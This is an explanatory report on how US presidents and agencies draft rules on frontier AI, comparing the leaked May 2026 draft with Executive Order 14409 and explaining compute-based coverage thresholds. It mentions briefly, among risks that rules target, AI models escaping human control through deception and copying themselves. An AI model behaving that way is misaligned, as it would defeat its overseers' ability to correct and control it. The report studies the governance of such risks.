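# How the US executive branch drafts rules on advanced AI, and the disputes over how strict they should be

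## How the executive branch makes rules

The US president and federal agencies make rules on advanced AI through regulations, orders, directives and agreements. These rules try to govern frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models in existence when developers build them. They cover questions such as what a developer must tell the government about a model, whether officials may examine it before release, and how agencies should defend their computers against attackers who use such models.

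The executive branch is handling these questions because Congress has not answered them. In June 2026, a bipartisan group of House members released a discussion draft of a frontier AI law, according to the law firm briefing *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (Akin Gump, 2026). In late October, another law firm briefing, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), still listed a frontier AI bill as under consideration in Congress. Executive rulemaking is common in other areas too. Agencies issued 2,441 law-like regulations in 2025, while Congress passed 68 laws, according to the *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026).

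News reports tend to call all of the resulting documents "AI rules", but a company can be taken to court for breaking some of them, while others are promises it can drop at any time.

### The instruments and their legal force

A regulation is the strongest kind of rule the executive branch can make. It is a general rule with the force of law, and it can impose duties on private companies and penalties for violating them. An agency can issue one only where a statute gives it the power. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency must normally go through notice and comment, in which it publishes a proposal, takes comments from the public, and responds to them in the final rule. Repealing a regulation normally requires the same procedure, so regulations survive a change of president better than the other kinds of rules do. Congress can also cancel a recent regulation under the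 Congressional Review Act.

Courts can set aside a regulation if the agency skipped a required step or if the statute does not give the agency the authority it claims. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of statutes, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center finds that the government now appears to win significantly fewer disputes over those readings. An agency regulating frontier models today would be vulnerable to such a challenge because it would rely mostly on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes.

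An executive order is a written command from the president, mostly to his own officials. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on powers that Congress has given him. So a president can order the Commerce Department to work on a rule for AI developers, but he cannot command the developers directly unless some law already lets him. Executive Order 14434 of September 2026, for example, tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order puts no obligations on private parties and carries no penalty. Only Congress can change the statutory definition of AI.

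Executive orders stay in force when a president leaves office, but the next president can revoke them with a signature. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required most federal contractors to post notices telling workers they did not have to join a union. Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in 2001, and Obama revoked it again in 2009. Donald Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, on his first day back in office.

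Executive orders are difficult to challenge in court. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that nobody can challenge the president's own actions directly under the Administrative Procedure Act, and procedural attacks on orders have failed in practice. Challengers instead argue that the president had no power to issue the order, or they sue the agency that carries it out, because the Act covers agency actions. When the president's power is in dispute, judges use a test from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown*, the case in which the Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Under that test, the president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, weakest when the action defies the will of Congress, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. An order on frontier models with no statute behind it would probably fall into the last category.

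Presidents also issue memoranda, such as National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of June 2026, on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. Richards sees no clear difference in substance between memoranda and executive orders, but orders and proclamations of general effect must by law appear in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. One scholar whom Richards cites argues that a president can avoid this requirement by calling the document something else.

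The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issues memoranda that instruct agencies how to carry out a statute or an order. These memoranda rank below the president's own documents. *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025) is a memorandum explaining to agencies how the White House would review their regulations. Clark was then acting head of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the OMB unit that conducts those reviews. OMB memoranda bind agencies, and OMB can replace or withdraw them with another memorandum. Courts can in principle review OMB's actions because OMB, unlike the president, is an agency, but a memorandum about internal procedure gives outsiders few grounds to sue.

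The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues binding operational directives only to civilian federal agencies, which must comply by a deadline. The directives do not bind private companies, though Akin Gump expects those the White House ordered in June 2026 to affect contractors through new technical requirements in government purchasing. The department can revise or withdraw a directive, and outsiders have trouble getting a court to review one. Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, challenged a 2017 directive that required agencies to remove its software, but a federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2018 for lack of standing.

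Voluntary frameworks and agreements have the least legal force. Companies choose whether to join and can leave, the government can also withdraw, and courts ordinarily have nothing to enforce. The main current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from iDNES.cz, notes that Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that it is not legally binding. Courts may still become involved indirectly. Arnold & Porter warn that such commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Crowell & Moring note that the signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

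Legal rank is a poor guide to what an agency can do at short notice. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model, as Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes. Neither of the two presidential documents on AI from earlier that month had mentioned export controls. An agency that already holds a strong power under an old statute can sometimes use it against a single company, even while public debate is focused on a new order.

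### From draft to regulation

If the Commerce Department wanted to require AI developers to report the results of their safety tests, its staff would draft the rule and a case for regulating at all. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866, published in the Federal Register as *Regulatory Planning and Review* (1993) and still in force, requires the agency to identify the problem, compare alternatives (including doing nothing), and choose the option with the greatest net benefits unless a statute requires something else. Since 2025, Executive Order 14192 has also required agencies to eliminate ten existing regulations for every new one.

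OIRA then decides whether the rule is "significant", because it reviews only significant ones. The agency sends a list of planned rules, and OIRA has 10 working days to claim any that the agency has marked as minor. A rule counts as significant if it may

- affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or do material harm to a sector, to jobs, to public health or the like;
- conflict with what another agency is doing;
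- materially change the budgetary impact of grants, fees, loans or entitlements;
- raise novel legal or policy issues.

Almost any rule on frontier models would meet the last test, even if it cost little. Clark adds that OIRA reads that test together with the "major questions doctrine", under which courts expect an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides something of great economic or political importance.

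During review, an OIRA desk officer sends the draft to other affected agencies, White House policy councils and legal offices. All correspondence between agencies about the rule must go through OIRA. This is the regulatory version of interagency clearance, in which officials circulate a draft for comment and consent before issuing it. Reviewers check whether the draft complies with the law, whether its analysis is sound and whether it fits the president's priorities. OIRA can clear it unchanged, clear it with changes or return it for reconsideration, and the agency can withdraw it. If agency heads cannot agree with each other or with OMB, the president decides, or the vice president does at the president's request.

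OIRA has pushed agencies harder at some times than at others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking*, OIRA acted as a "gatekeeper" in its first 12 years, as a "counselor" under Clinton, and later as a gatekeeper again.

OIRA has 10 working days to review preliminary documents, such as a notice of inquiry, and 90 calendar days for other drafts, or 45 if it has already reviewed the same material and nothing important has changed. The OMB director can extend a review once, by up to 30 days. The agency head can also ask for an extension, and the order doesn't limit those extensions. The Federal Register text lets an agency publish if the time runs out and OIRA hasn't returned the draft, but Clark tells agencies that they may publish only after OIRA has concluded its review. The 90-day limit is not a reliable guide to how long a review will take. ACUS (2014), a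 study for the federal body that advises on administrative procedure, lists rules that had been at OIRA for more than a year.

After clearance, the agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register and opens it to comment, usually for at least 60 days under Executive Order 12866. Staff read the comments, respond to them and revise the text. The final version goes back to OIRA for review before the agency publishes it in the Federal Register. Opponents can then challenge it in court.

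OIRA posts a public list of the rules it is reviewing and updates it daily. It also publishes the subject, date and participants of its meetings with outsiders, according to its *Regulatory Review Disclosure*. On 19 July 2026, the list, titled *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), included an Agriculture Department proposal on biotechnology products that had arrived on 8 June. The list covers regulations that agencies submit under Executive Order 12866, not draft executive orders. Draft rules stay confidential during review, but once a rule is published, the agency must identify the changes it made at OIRA's suggestion, and OIRA must release the documents the two exchanged.

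The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", and in October 2025 Clark encouraged agencies to use that exception to repeal rules they consider "facially unlawful". According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, he also promised to review those repeals within 14 days and other deregulatory actions backed by a factual record within 28. A new duty on AI developers would get neither of these faster reviews, so it is currently procedurally easier to remove a rule than to make one.

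Until 2025, Executive Order 12866 exempted independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, from OIRA review. Trump largely ended this exemption in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215 (Federal Register, 2025), which requires these agencies to send significant rules to OIRA before publication. The Federal Reserve's monetary policy remains exempt, but its regulation of banks is now subject to review. The order also binds every executive-branch employee to the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general, so a commission that wanted to extend an old consumer-protection law to AI would need the White House to agree with its reading.

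### From draft to executive order

The second route is shorter and mostly out of sight. It can start from the top, when the president asks an official for a draft, or from below, when an agency wants a policy that it has no power to impose on other agencies. The formal steps are in an order that President Kennedy signed, available as the Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 11030* (1962):

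1. The originating agency sends the draft to the OMB director with a letter explaining its purpose, its effect and its relation to existing law.
2. If the director approves, he passes it to the attorney general, who considers its form and legality. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel does this work.
3. The Office of the Federal Register checks the style and looks for typing errors. In urgent cases the attorney general can skip this step and send the draft straight to the president.
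4. The president signs, or doesn't.

If OMB or the attorney general rejects a draft, it can still go to the president, as long as a statement of their reasons goes with it.

Most of the argument happens around the first step, when OMB circulates the text to interested agencies. Richards, citing a scholar's interviews with former officials, says agencies fight over the exact wording, commonly through at least three drafts and three rounds of comments. Presidents rarely take part at this stage. After the legal review, the White House staff secretary makes sure the relevant offices support the draft, then sends it to the president with a memo on any remaining disagreements.

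These procedures are unenforceable because Kennedy's order sets no consequence for ignoring them, and presidents have issued important orders without following them. One reason, according to a scholarly account that Richards cites, is the fear that a draft will leak to the press.

The public has no part in these steps. Executive Order 11030 does not require the White House to announce a draft, open a docket or take public comments. Nor does it require the White House to log meetings with companies or explain why a provision disappeared between drafts. The first official text appears after the president signs, and the Federal Register prints it at least a day later, typically several. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, his June 2026 order on frontier models and cybersecurity, on a Tuesday, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and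 Security* (2026) that Friday. Anything known about its earlier drafts comes from leaks and from people who talked to reporters.

An executive order can also assign agencies work that does not involve notice-and-comment rulemaking. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers" and does not require them to consult anyone else outside government. Because the framework is not binding, it is not a regulation and does not have to go through notice and comment.

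### The agencies that recur

These bodies turn up in nearly every dispute over AI rules. The descriptions largely follow Horizon, which places technical experts in government.

- The Commerce Department contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit that tests AI models under voluntary agreements with developers; until 2025 it was the US AI Safety Institute.
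- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency of the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.
- CISA runs cyber defence for most of the civilian government and advises operators of critical infrastructure.
- The Treasury Department looks after the security of the financial sector and was a newcomer to AI policy in 2026.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is a White House office of a few dozen people that coordinates cybersecurity policy and reportedly led much of the drafting of Executive Order 14409.
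- The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), under Michael Kratsios, is the office of the president's science adviser.

### Main US instruments on frontier AI, October 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Instrument or event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| 11 September 2024 | Commerce proposes a regulation on reporting by developers of advanced AI models |
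| 24 October 2024 | President Biden issues a national security memorandum on AI |
| 15 January 2025 | Commerce publishes an interim rule on exports of AI chips and model weights |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 23 January 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on removing barriers to American leadership in AI |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will rescind the January export rule |
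| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security |
| June 2026 | President Trump issues National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 |
| June 2026 | Commerce uses export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model |
| 2 July 2026 | Deadline under Executive Order 14409 for CISA's binding operational directives |
| 1 August 2026 | Deadline under Executive Order 14409 for the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework |
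| 29 September 2026 | Six companies and President Trump sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| 29 September 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14434 on the term "Super Intelligence" |
| 4 October 2026 | President Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency task force with 120 days to report |
| Late November 2026 | Deadline under Executive Order 14434 for a proposed statutory definition of "Super Intelligence" |
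| Early December 2026 | AI companies meet government officials on carrying out the Accord, as iDNES.cz reports |
| 31 December 2026 | Companies' own deadline for internal teams and outside auditors under the Accord |

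## What makes a rule strict

President Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026, called off the signing hours beforehand, and signed a revised text on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. The cancelled version had "stricter requirements", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works at the lobbying firm BGR, called the signed order "practically the same document". Part of the disagreement arises because people use "strict" to describe several different demands a rule can make.

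### Seven dimensions of stringency

Stringency is how much a rule demands, and it has seven dimensions:

- Bindingness is whether a company can refuse.
- Coverage is which companies and models the rule applies to.
- Timing is when a company must act and how long it must then wait. For frontier models the main question is the pre-release access window, the time the government may examine a model before its developer gives it to others.
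- Depth of access is what officials get to examine. It could be a summary of the company's own tests, ordinary use of the model, a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, or the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
- The decision-maker is whoever settles whether the rule applies to a model and what happens next. That could be the developer, a civilian agency or an intelligence agency.
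- Publicity is who learns the results of the tests.
- Penalties are what a company loses by not complying, such as money or government contracts.

A rule can be strict on one dimension and lenient on another. The regulation that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 would have required developers to report to the government. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, requires nothing of developers, but it seeks deeper access by inviting them to hand over the model itself.

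Negotiators can also trade one dimension against another. Suppose a draft has a voluntary 90-day testing window, and officials who want compulsory testing offer to shorten the window to 14 days if companies accept it. The new draft would be stricter because testing is compulsory, but looser on timing. A company that already planned to volunteer would probably prefer it.

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports two very different reactions to the signed order. Senator Bernie Sanders objected that the order is voluntary and "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a win for the "military-industrial complex" and warned that open-ended orders give officials more ways to control AI development. Sanders was concerned with whether the order is binding, while Thierer was concerned with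 who decides and how much they might decide later.

### The May draft and the signed order

The May draft is public because somebody leaked it. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed a copy from a source with knowledge of the negotiations, and said Politico appeared to have published it first. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, quotes Politico's copy, and the main passages it quotes match Gizmodo's. The White House did not immediately respond to Gizmodo, but the signed order repeats nearly all of the leaked text, which is good evidence that the leak was genuine. Other drafts may have circulated, since Gold and Holmes (2026), in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, attribute the 90-day window to "one version" of the order.

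The table compares Gizmodo's copy with the order as the Federal Register printed it.

| Clause | Leaked May draft | Order signed on 2 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy of promoting AI innovation and security without "overly burdensome regulation" | Same | Wording only |
| 2(a), 2(b) | Within 30 days, the Committee on National Security Systems and the Secretary of War prioritise the cyber defence of national security and military systems | Same | None |
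| 2(c) | Within 30 days, CISA issues binding operational directives for civilian agencies and helps agencies, states and critical infrastructure operators get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate | Same | Wording only |
| 2(d) | Within 30 days, the Treasury forms a clearinghouse, which industry may join, to find software flaws and distribute patches | Same | None |
| 2(e) | Within 30 days, OMB looks for grant money for AI vulnerability detection | Same | None |
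| 2(f) | Within 60 days, the federal personnel office expands cybersecurity hiring | Same | Wording only |
| 3, opening | Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA set up the frontier model scheme, consulting the director of NIST among others | They consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST | Secretary of Commerce added |
| 3(a) | A classified benchmarking process; the NSA director determines when a model counts as covered | Same | None |
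| 3(b)(i) | Developers can engage the government to find out whether a model is covered | Same | Wording only |
| 3(b)(ii) | Developers can give the government access for up to 90 days before release to "other trusted partners" | Up to 30 days | Maximum cut by 60 days |
| 3(b)(iii) | Developers and the government select the trusted partners together | Same | Numbering only |
| 3(c) | Nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits | Same | None |
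| 4 | The attorney general prioritises prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Same | None |
| 5 | General provisions, including that the order gives nobody a right to sue | Same | Wording only |

Only two of the changes affect what anyone has to do. BGR picked out the same two.

One change from the May draft is the shorter access window. Another is that other agencies must now consult the director of NIST through the Secretary of Commerce, to whom the director already reported, rather than directly. This may give Commerce more influence or add a step to the process, but it doesn't change what the government asks of companies.

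The ban on licensing in clause 3(c) is the same in both versions and responds to an idea some officials had raised that spring. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses for new medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. India tried something similar in 2024. According to The Indian Express' *Why US President Donald Trump has issued order seeking oversight*, its IT ministry told AI platforms to get government permission before launching "under-testing, unreliable" services, then withdrew the advisory two weeks later after heavy criticism.

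The ban gives companies limited protection. It stops agencies from citing section 3 as authority for a licence, but an order alone couldn't have created one, and a later order can remove the ban. Clause 5 also preserves every power agencies already hold under other laws, including the export controls the Commerce Department used that same month.

The order is stricter about who decides. After consulting other officials, the NSA director sets the threshold for a covered frontier model, a process that both versions keep classified. Developers also share the choice of trusted partners, the outside organisations that get a model early to strengthen their own defences. Before the order, developers ran such programmes themselves. Under Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic gave a group of companies its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

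WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the partners given early access to models as "government-selected", which overstates the government's role. Under the order, developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select" them. The order doesn't specify who decides if the two sides disagree, and it gives no selection criteria. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* warns that the missing criteria matter commercially, since a business that gets a model early may gain an edge over one that doesn't.

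### Where the access window ends

In both the draft and the signed order, the window runs up to the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", but many reports wrongly said it ended at public release. Fortune (2026) described government vetting "for up to a month before their public release", and WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* also counted the 30 days back from public release. The word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first trusted partner, so the model goes to the government first, then to the other trusted partners, and then to the public.

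Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and gave it to its Glasswing partners, but Gold and Holmes reported on 21 May that the model still wasn't public. If the window ended at public release, a developer could give its partners a model in April, give officials access in May and still follow the framework. Under the actual wording, officials get access before the partners do. The public might then wait much longer than 30 days, because the order puts no limit on how long the partner stage lasts.

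The difference also affects foreign governments. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that an industry source asked whether a 90-day window would stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. If a foreign testing institute counts as an "other trusted partner", it has to wait until the US government's window closes. Cutting the window to 30 days shortens the wait but doesn't settle whether the institute has to wait at all.

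Reports also disagreed on whether the number was a minimum or a maximum. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the day before the planned signing, said that companies would share models "at least 90 days" ahead, while the leaked draft has "up to 90 days". Axios may have been describing another version, but the number is a maximum in both the leaked draft and the order Trump signed. Under the signed order, a developer could offer the government ten days, or the 14 that some companies wanted, and still be within the framework, though officials may press for the full 30.

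The time limit doesn't apply to every step that could delay a release. The order sets no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered or for agreeing on the trusted partners. A developer that waits three weeks for an answer on coverage and then gives officials 30 days would wait more than seven weeks in total.

### A real loosening or nearly the same document

The framework in the leaked draft of the executive order was already voluntary, and the draft already contained the licensing ban. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) and Axios presented the signed order as a retreat. The Next Web went further, contrasting it with "90-day mandatory testing" in the earlier draft, and The Record wrote of a "previously mandated" 90 days. Both descriptions contradict the leaked draft, which the outlets may have confused with the licensing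 idea that officials had discussed earlier in the spring.

Axios also reported, citing one source, what David Sacks, the former White House AI czar who was still advising it from outside, had won in the negotiations. The source said that he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for the licensing ban, and that Sacks also secured a 30-day window, a voluntary framework when some officials wanted a mandatory one, and an agreement that the order would apply only to advanced models. The source may be right, but only the 30-day window differs between the two texts. If Sacks won the other points in the text, he either won them before the leaked draft or defended them afterwards. The agreement about advanced models may concern how officials will apply the order, which would make it looser in practice without changing the text.

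Cooksey argues that the order kept most of what the industry had complained about. The government still sets the standard for a covered model and has a say in who gets early access, and companies still fear that a voluntary system will become mandatory. He calls the shorter window a "minor win" for the industry and for Sacks. Two officials also told WIRED that the administration made few substantive changes to the text beyond the window. CSIS finds the two versions "largely similar", though it considers the signed one an even lighter touch. It doubts that either would have changed much, since most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release.

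Sacks disagreed about how much the window matters. In a post that The Indian Express quotes, he called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could let the government test during their own pre-release work and so comply "without delaying new model releases".

Suppose a developer needs *P* days for its own tests and preparations before giving a model to its first partners, and the government examines the finished model for *W* days at the same time. The government's examination then delays the release by *W* − *P* days, or not at all if *P* is larger.

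| Developer's own preparation | 14-day window | 30-day window | 90-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | No delay | 16 days | 76 days |
| 30 days | No delay | No delay | 60 days |

The preparation times are invented, but they show that Sacks has a point. If a developer needs a month for its own preparation, the cut from 90 to 30 days removes the whole delay, and a further cut to 14 would save it no time. A developer that prepares faster would still want 14. Also, only preparation before the first partners get the model counts, and that may take much less time than preparing for a public launch.

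Cooksey is right that the document is nearly the same. It loosened on timing, stayed the same on five dimensions, and changed on the decision-maker only by bringing in the Secretary of Commerce. But some companies had fought over timing, and a two-thirds cut there could matter more to them than several changes elsewhere. It could also matter very little, because the framework is voluntary. The version Trump rejected was stricter on timing, but "stricter requirements" is too broad a description of it.

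### What evaluators can do in 14, 30 or 90 days

Two anonymous sources told Gold and Holmes that some of the companies involved preferred "a shorter period, such as 14 days", and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, attributes the same claim to The Information and other media. No company asked for 14 days on the record in these reports, and none of the reports gives a technical argument for that period.

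SC Media's *Trump executive order on AI calls for voluntary 30-day review period* quotes security executives on how long the tests need. Klaas Meinke of Hadrian thought 30 days was enough because the government would be looking for known kinds of risk, and the evaluations are "fairly straightforward" once a framework exists. John Watters of iCOUNTER called 30 days a reasonable start, but said evaluators also have to work out how attackers would use a model at scale and how much faster it would make them. Diana Kelley of Noma Security considered a 90-day review useful, but only as one checkpoint, because the risks change after release as customers connect a model to their own data and systems. These are opinions, not timings from real tests, and the government staff who do the work might give different answers.

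The steps in testing a model give a rough idea of what fits into each window. Evaluators have to get the model running on secure computers, run it on benchmark tasks, give it the tools a real attacker would have, let human experts try to draw out further capabilities, and check the results. If they find something dangerous, the developer needs time to fix it and the evaluators need time to retest.

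- In 14 days, a team with its benchmark ready could probably run the automated tasks and notice a large jump over earlier models. It would have little time to investigate a surprising result.
- In 30 days, it could add expert testing and perhaps one round of fixes.
- In 90 days, it could repeat that cycle and study the question Watters raises, of how attackers would use the model in a whole campaign.

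How much a team gets done also depends on its access to the model. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said that earlier government tests involved "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, which explained what they expected a model to do. The official said the government now felt ready for companies to "just give us your tool". Working independently is slower, at least at first, because evaluators have to discover what the company would have told them. If the government does get deeper access, it will have a third as much time to use it as the May draft allowed.

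According to WIRED, the window is also meant to let officials find and address vulnerabilities before the public gets the model. Repairs can take far longer than tests because every affected organisation has to install them. But the trusted partners get the model before the public does, so they can keep repairing their systems after the government's 30 days end. A short window is therefore easier to defend for patching than for measuring what the model can do.

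### What the order leaves to the framework

Three of the dimensions remain largely undefined in both texts. On depth of access, the order protects companies' confidential information and intellectual property but doesn't specify whether officials get the model's weights, a version without refusals, or only ordinary use. The order also sets no penalties. The law firm Steptoe suggests that participating companies may instead get rewards, such as less scrutiny from regulators or faster government purchasing, but the order promises neither.

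The order doesn't require agencies to publish their assessments, but it lets them share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate." Agencies were supposed to fill in the details in the voluntary framework. In early August, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still hadn't published it.

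AI safety advocates have criticised the secrecy. A columnist in Semafor's *View* grants that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, but argues that the government has little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. He thinks the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a reasonable argument for classifying test questions and results, but a weaker one for withholding the rest of the framework, such as how long officials may take and what a company can do if it disagrees with them.

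Without seeing the framework, outsiders can compare the two texts but can't tell how strict the scheme is in practice. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether companies may share models with foreign governments, who has access to the framework, and which models it covers.

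## Which models a rule covers

Most AI models pose no serious danger, so a rule on frontier models needs a measurable way to identify the models it covers. The Biden administration used the amount of computation that went into training a model. Executive Order 14409 uses the model's performance on a classified test of its cyber skills. Developers can estimate computation before training starts, but it is only a rough indicator of what the model will be able to do. Testing measures those abilities more directly but requires a model that already exists.

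### Training computation

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Commerce Department to require companies to report on their "dual-use foundation models". Companies had to describe their training plans, who held the weights, how they guarded against theft and sabotage, and what they found in red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its flaws.

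The order defined dual-use foundation models mainly by what they could do. Such a model had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), worked across a wide range of tasks, and performed well at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model that could not yet do these things still counted if a developer could "easily" modify it to do them, and safeguards against misuse did not exempt a model.

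Nobody can apply that definition to a model that doesn't exist yet, but the order also required companies to report planned training. So until Commerce set its own technical conditions, companies had to report any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

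Developers can estimate the computation with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. The table compares it with some other invented models.

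| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model | 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Same model, half the data | 10^12 | 10^13 | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| Small general model | 3 × 10^10 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 2.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Biological sequence model | 10^10 | 2 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^23 | Yes, under the lower threshold |

The formula is approximate. It overstates the count for models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, because only the parameters in use add to the count. If the large model in the table used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its training would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so the order would not cover it.

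The order also required anyone with a computing cluster whose theoretical maximum speed was at least 10^20 operations per second to report it. A cluster at that threshold would need at least 12 days or so to train a model at the 10^26 threshold, and around a month if it ran at 40% of its maximum speed. Officials could have used these reports to check the reports on models, by asking any company with a huge cluster and no reported model what it was doing with the cluster.

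### The 2024 reporting proposal

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as likely developers. It then drafted a regulation to require regular reports and to cover companies it hadn't identified. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, and the public had 30 days to comment, half the usual period under Executive Order 12866.

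BIS relied on the legal authority of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information to assess whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, so the government needs to know whether the most capable models are available, reliable and secure. It added that the government has to prepare for adversaries who use such models to develop weapons.

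An opponent could reply that a permanent duty to report safety tests is AI regulation presented as an industry survey. BIS had some good answers, since the Act lets the president require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and defines national defence to include homeland security. But its argument is weakest for tests of whether a model can copy itself or help amateurs make biological weapons, which have little to do with what defence contractors can produce. After *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves whether the Act covers such tests.

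The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold for models and left biological models to a separate survey. It changed the definition of a large cluster in two ways:

- The minimum speed of the network connecting the machines rose from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some clusters.
- The machines no longer had to be in a single data centre, which could bring in clusters spread over several sites.

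Every quarter, a company would have to report to BIS any activity above the thresholds, including activity planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would still have to confirm that for seven quarters. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies, and possibly none, exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

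BIS anticipated objections that quarterly reports were too frequent and that a government file on every large training run would attract spies. It asked for comments on the reporting schedule, the thresholds, and how to store the sensitive information. The Defense Production Act already bars officials from publishing what companies submit unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence.

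Executive Order 14110 required Commerce to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence on the thresholds. The proposal doesn't include their advice. The revised definition of a cluster is the only visible sign that officials reconsidered the order's numbers.

BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the instruction behind the proposal, and a proposed rule imposes no duties by itself. But the power to demand information comes from the Defense Production Act, not the order, so a later president could revive the plan as long as Congress keeps that power in force.

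### The 2025 export rule

BIS issued a much stricter rule on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of president. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) mostly concerned exports of AI chips, but it also controlled the export of model weights for the first time. BIS was worried about theft, because someone who steals a model's weights can copy them and send them anywhere instantly.

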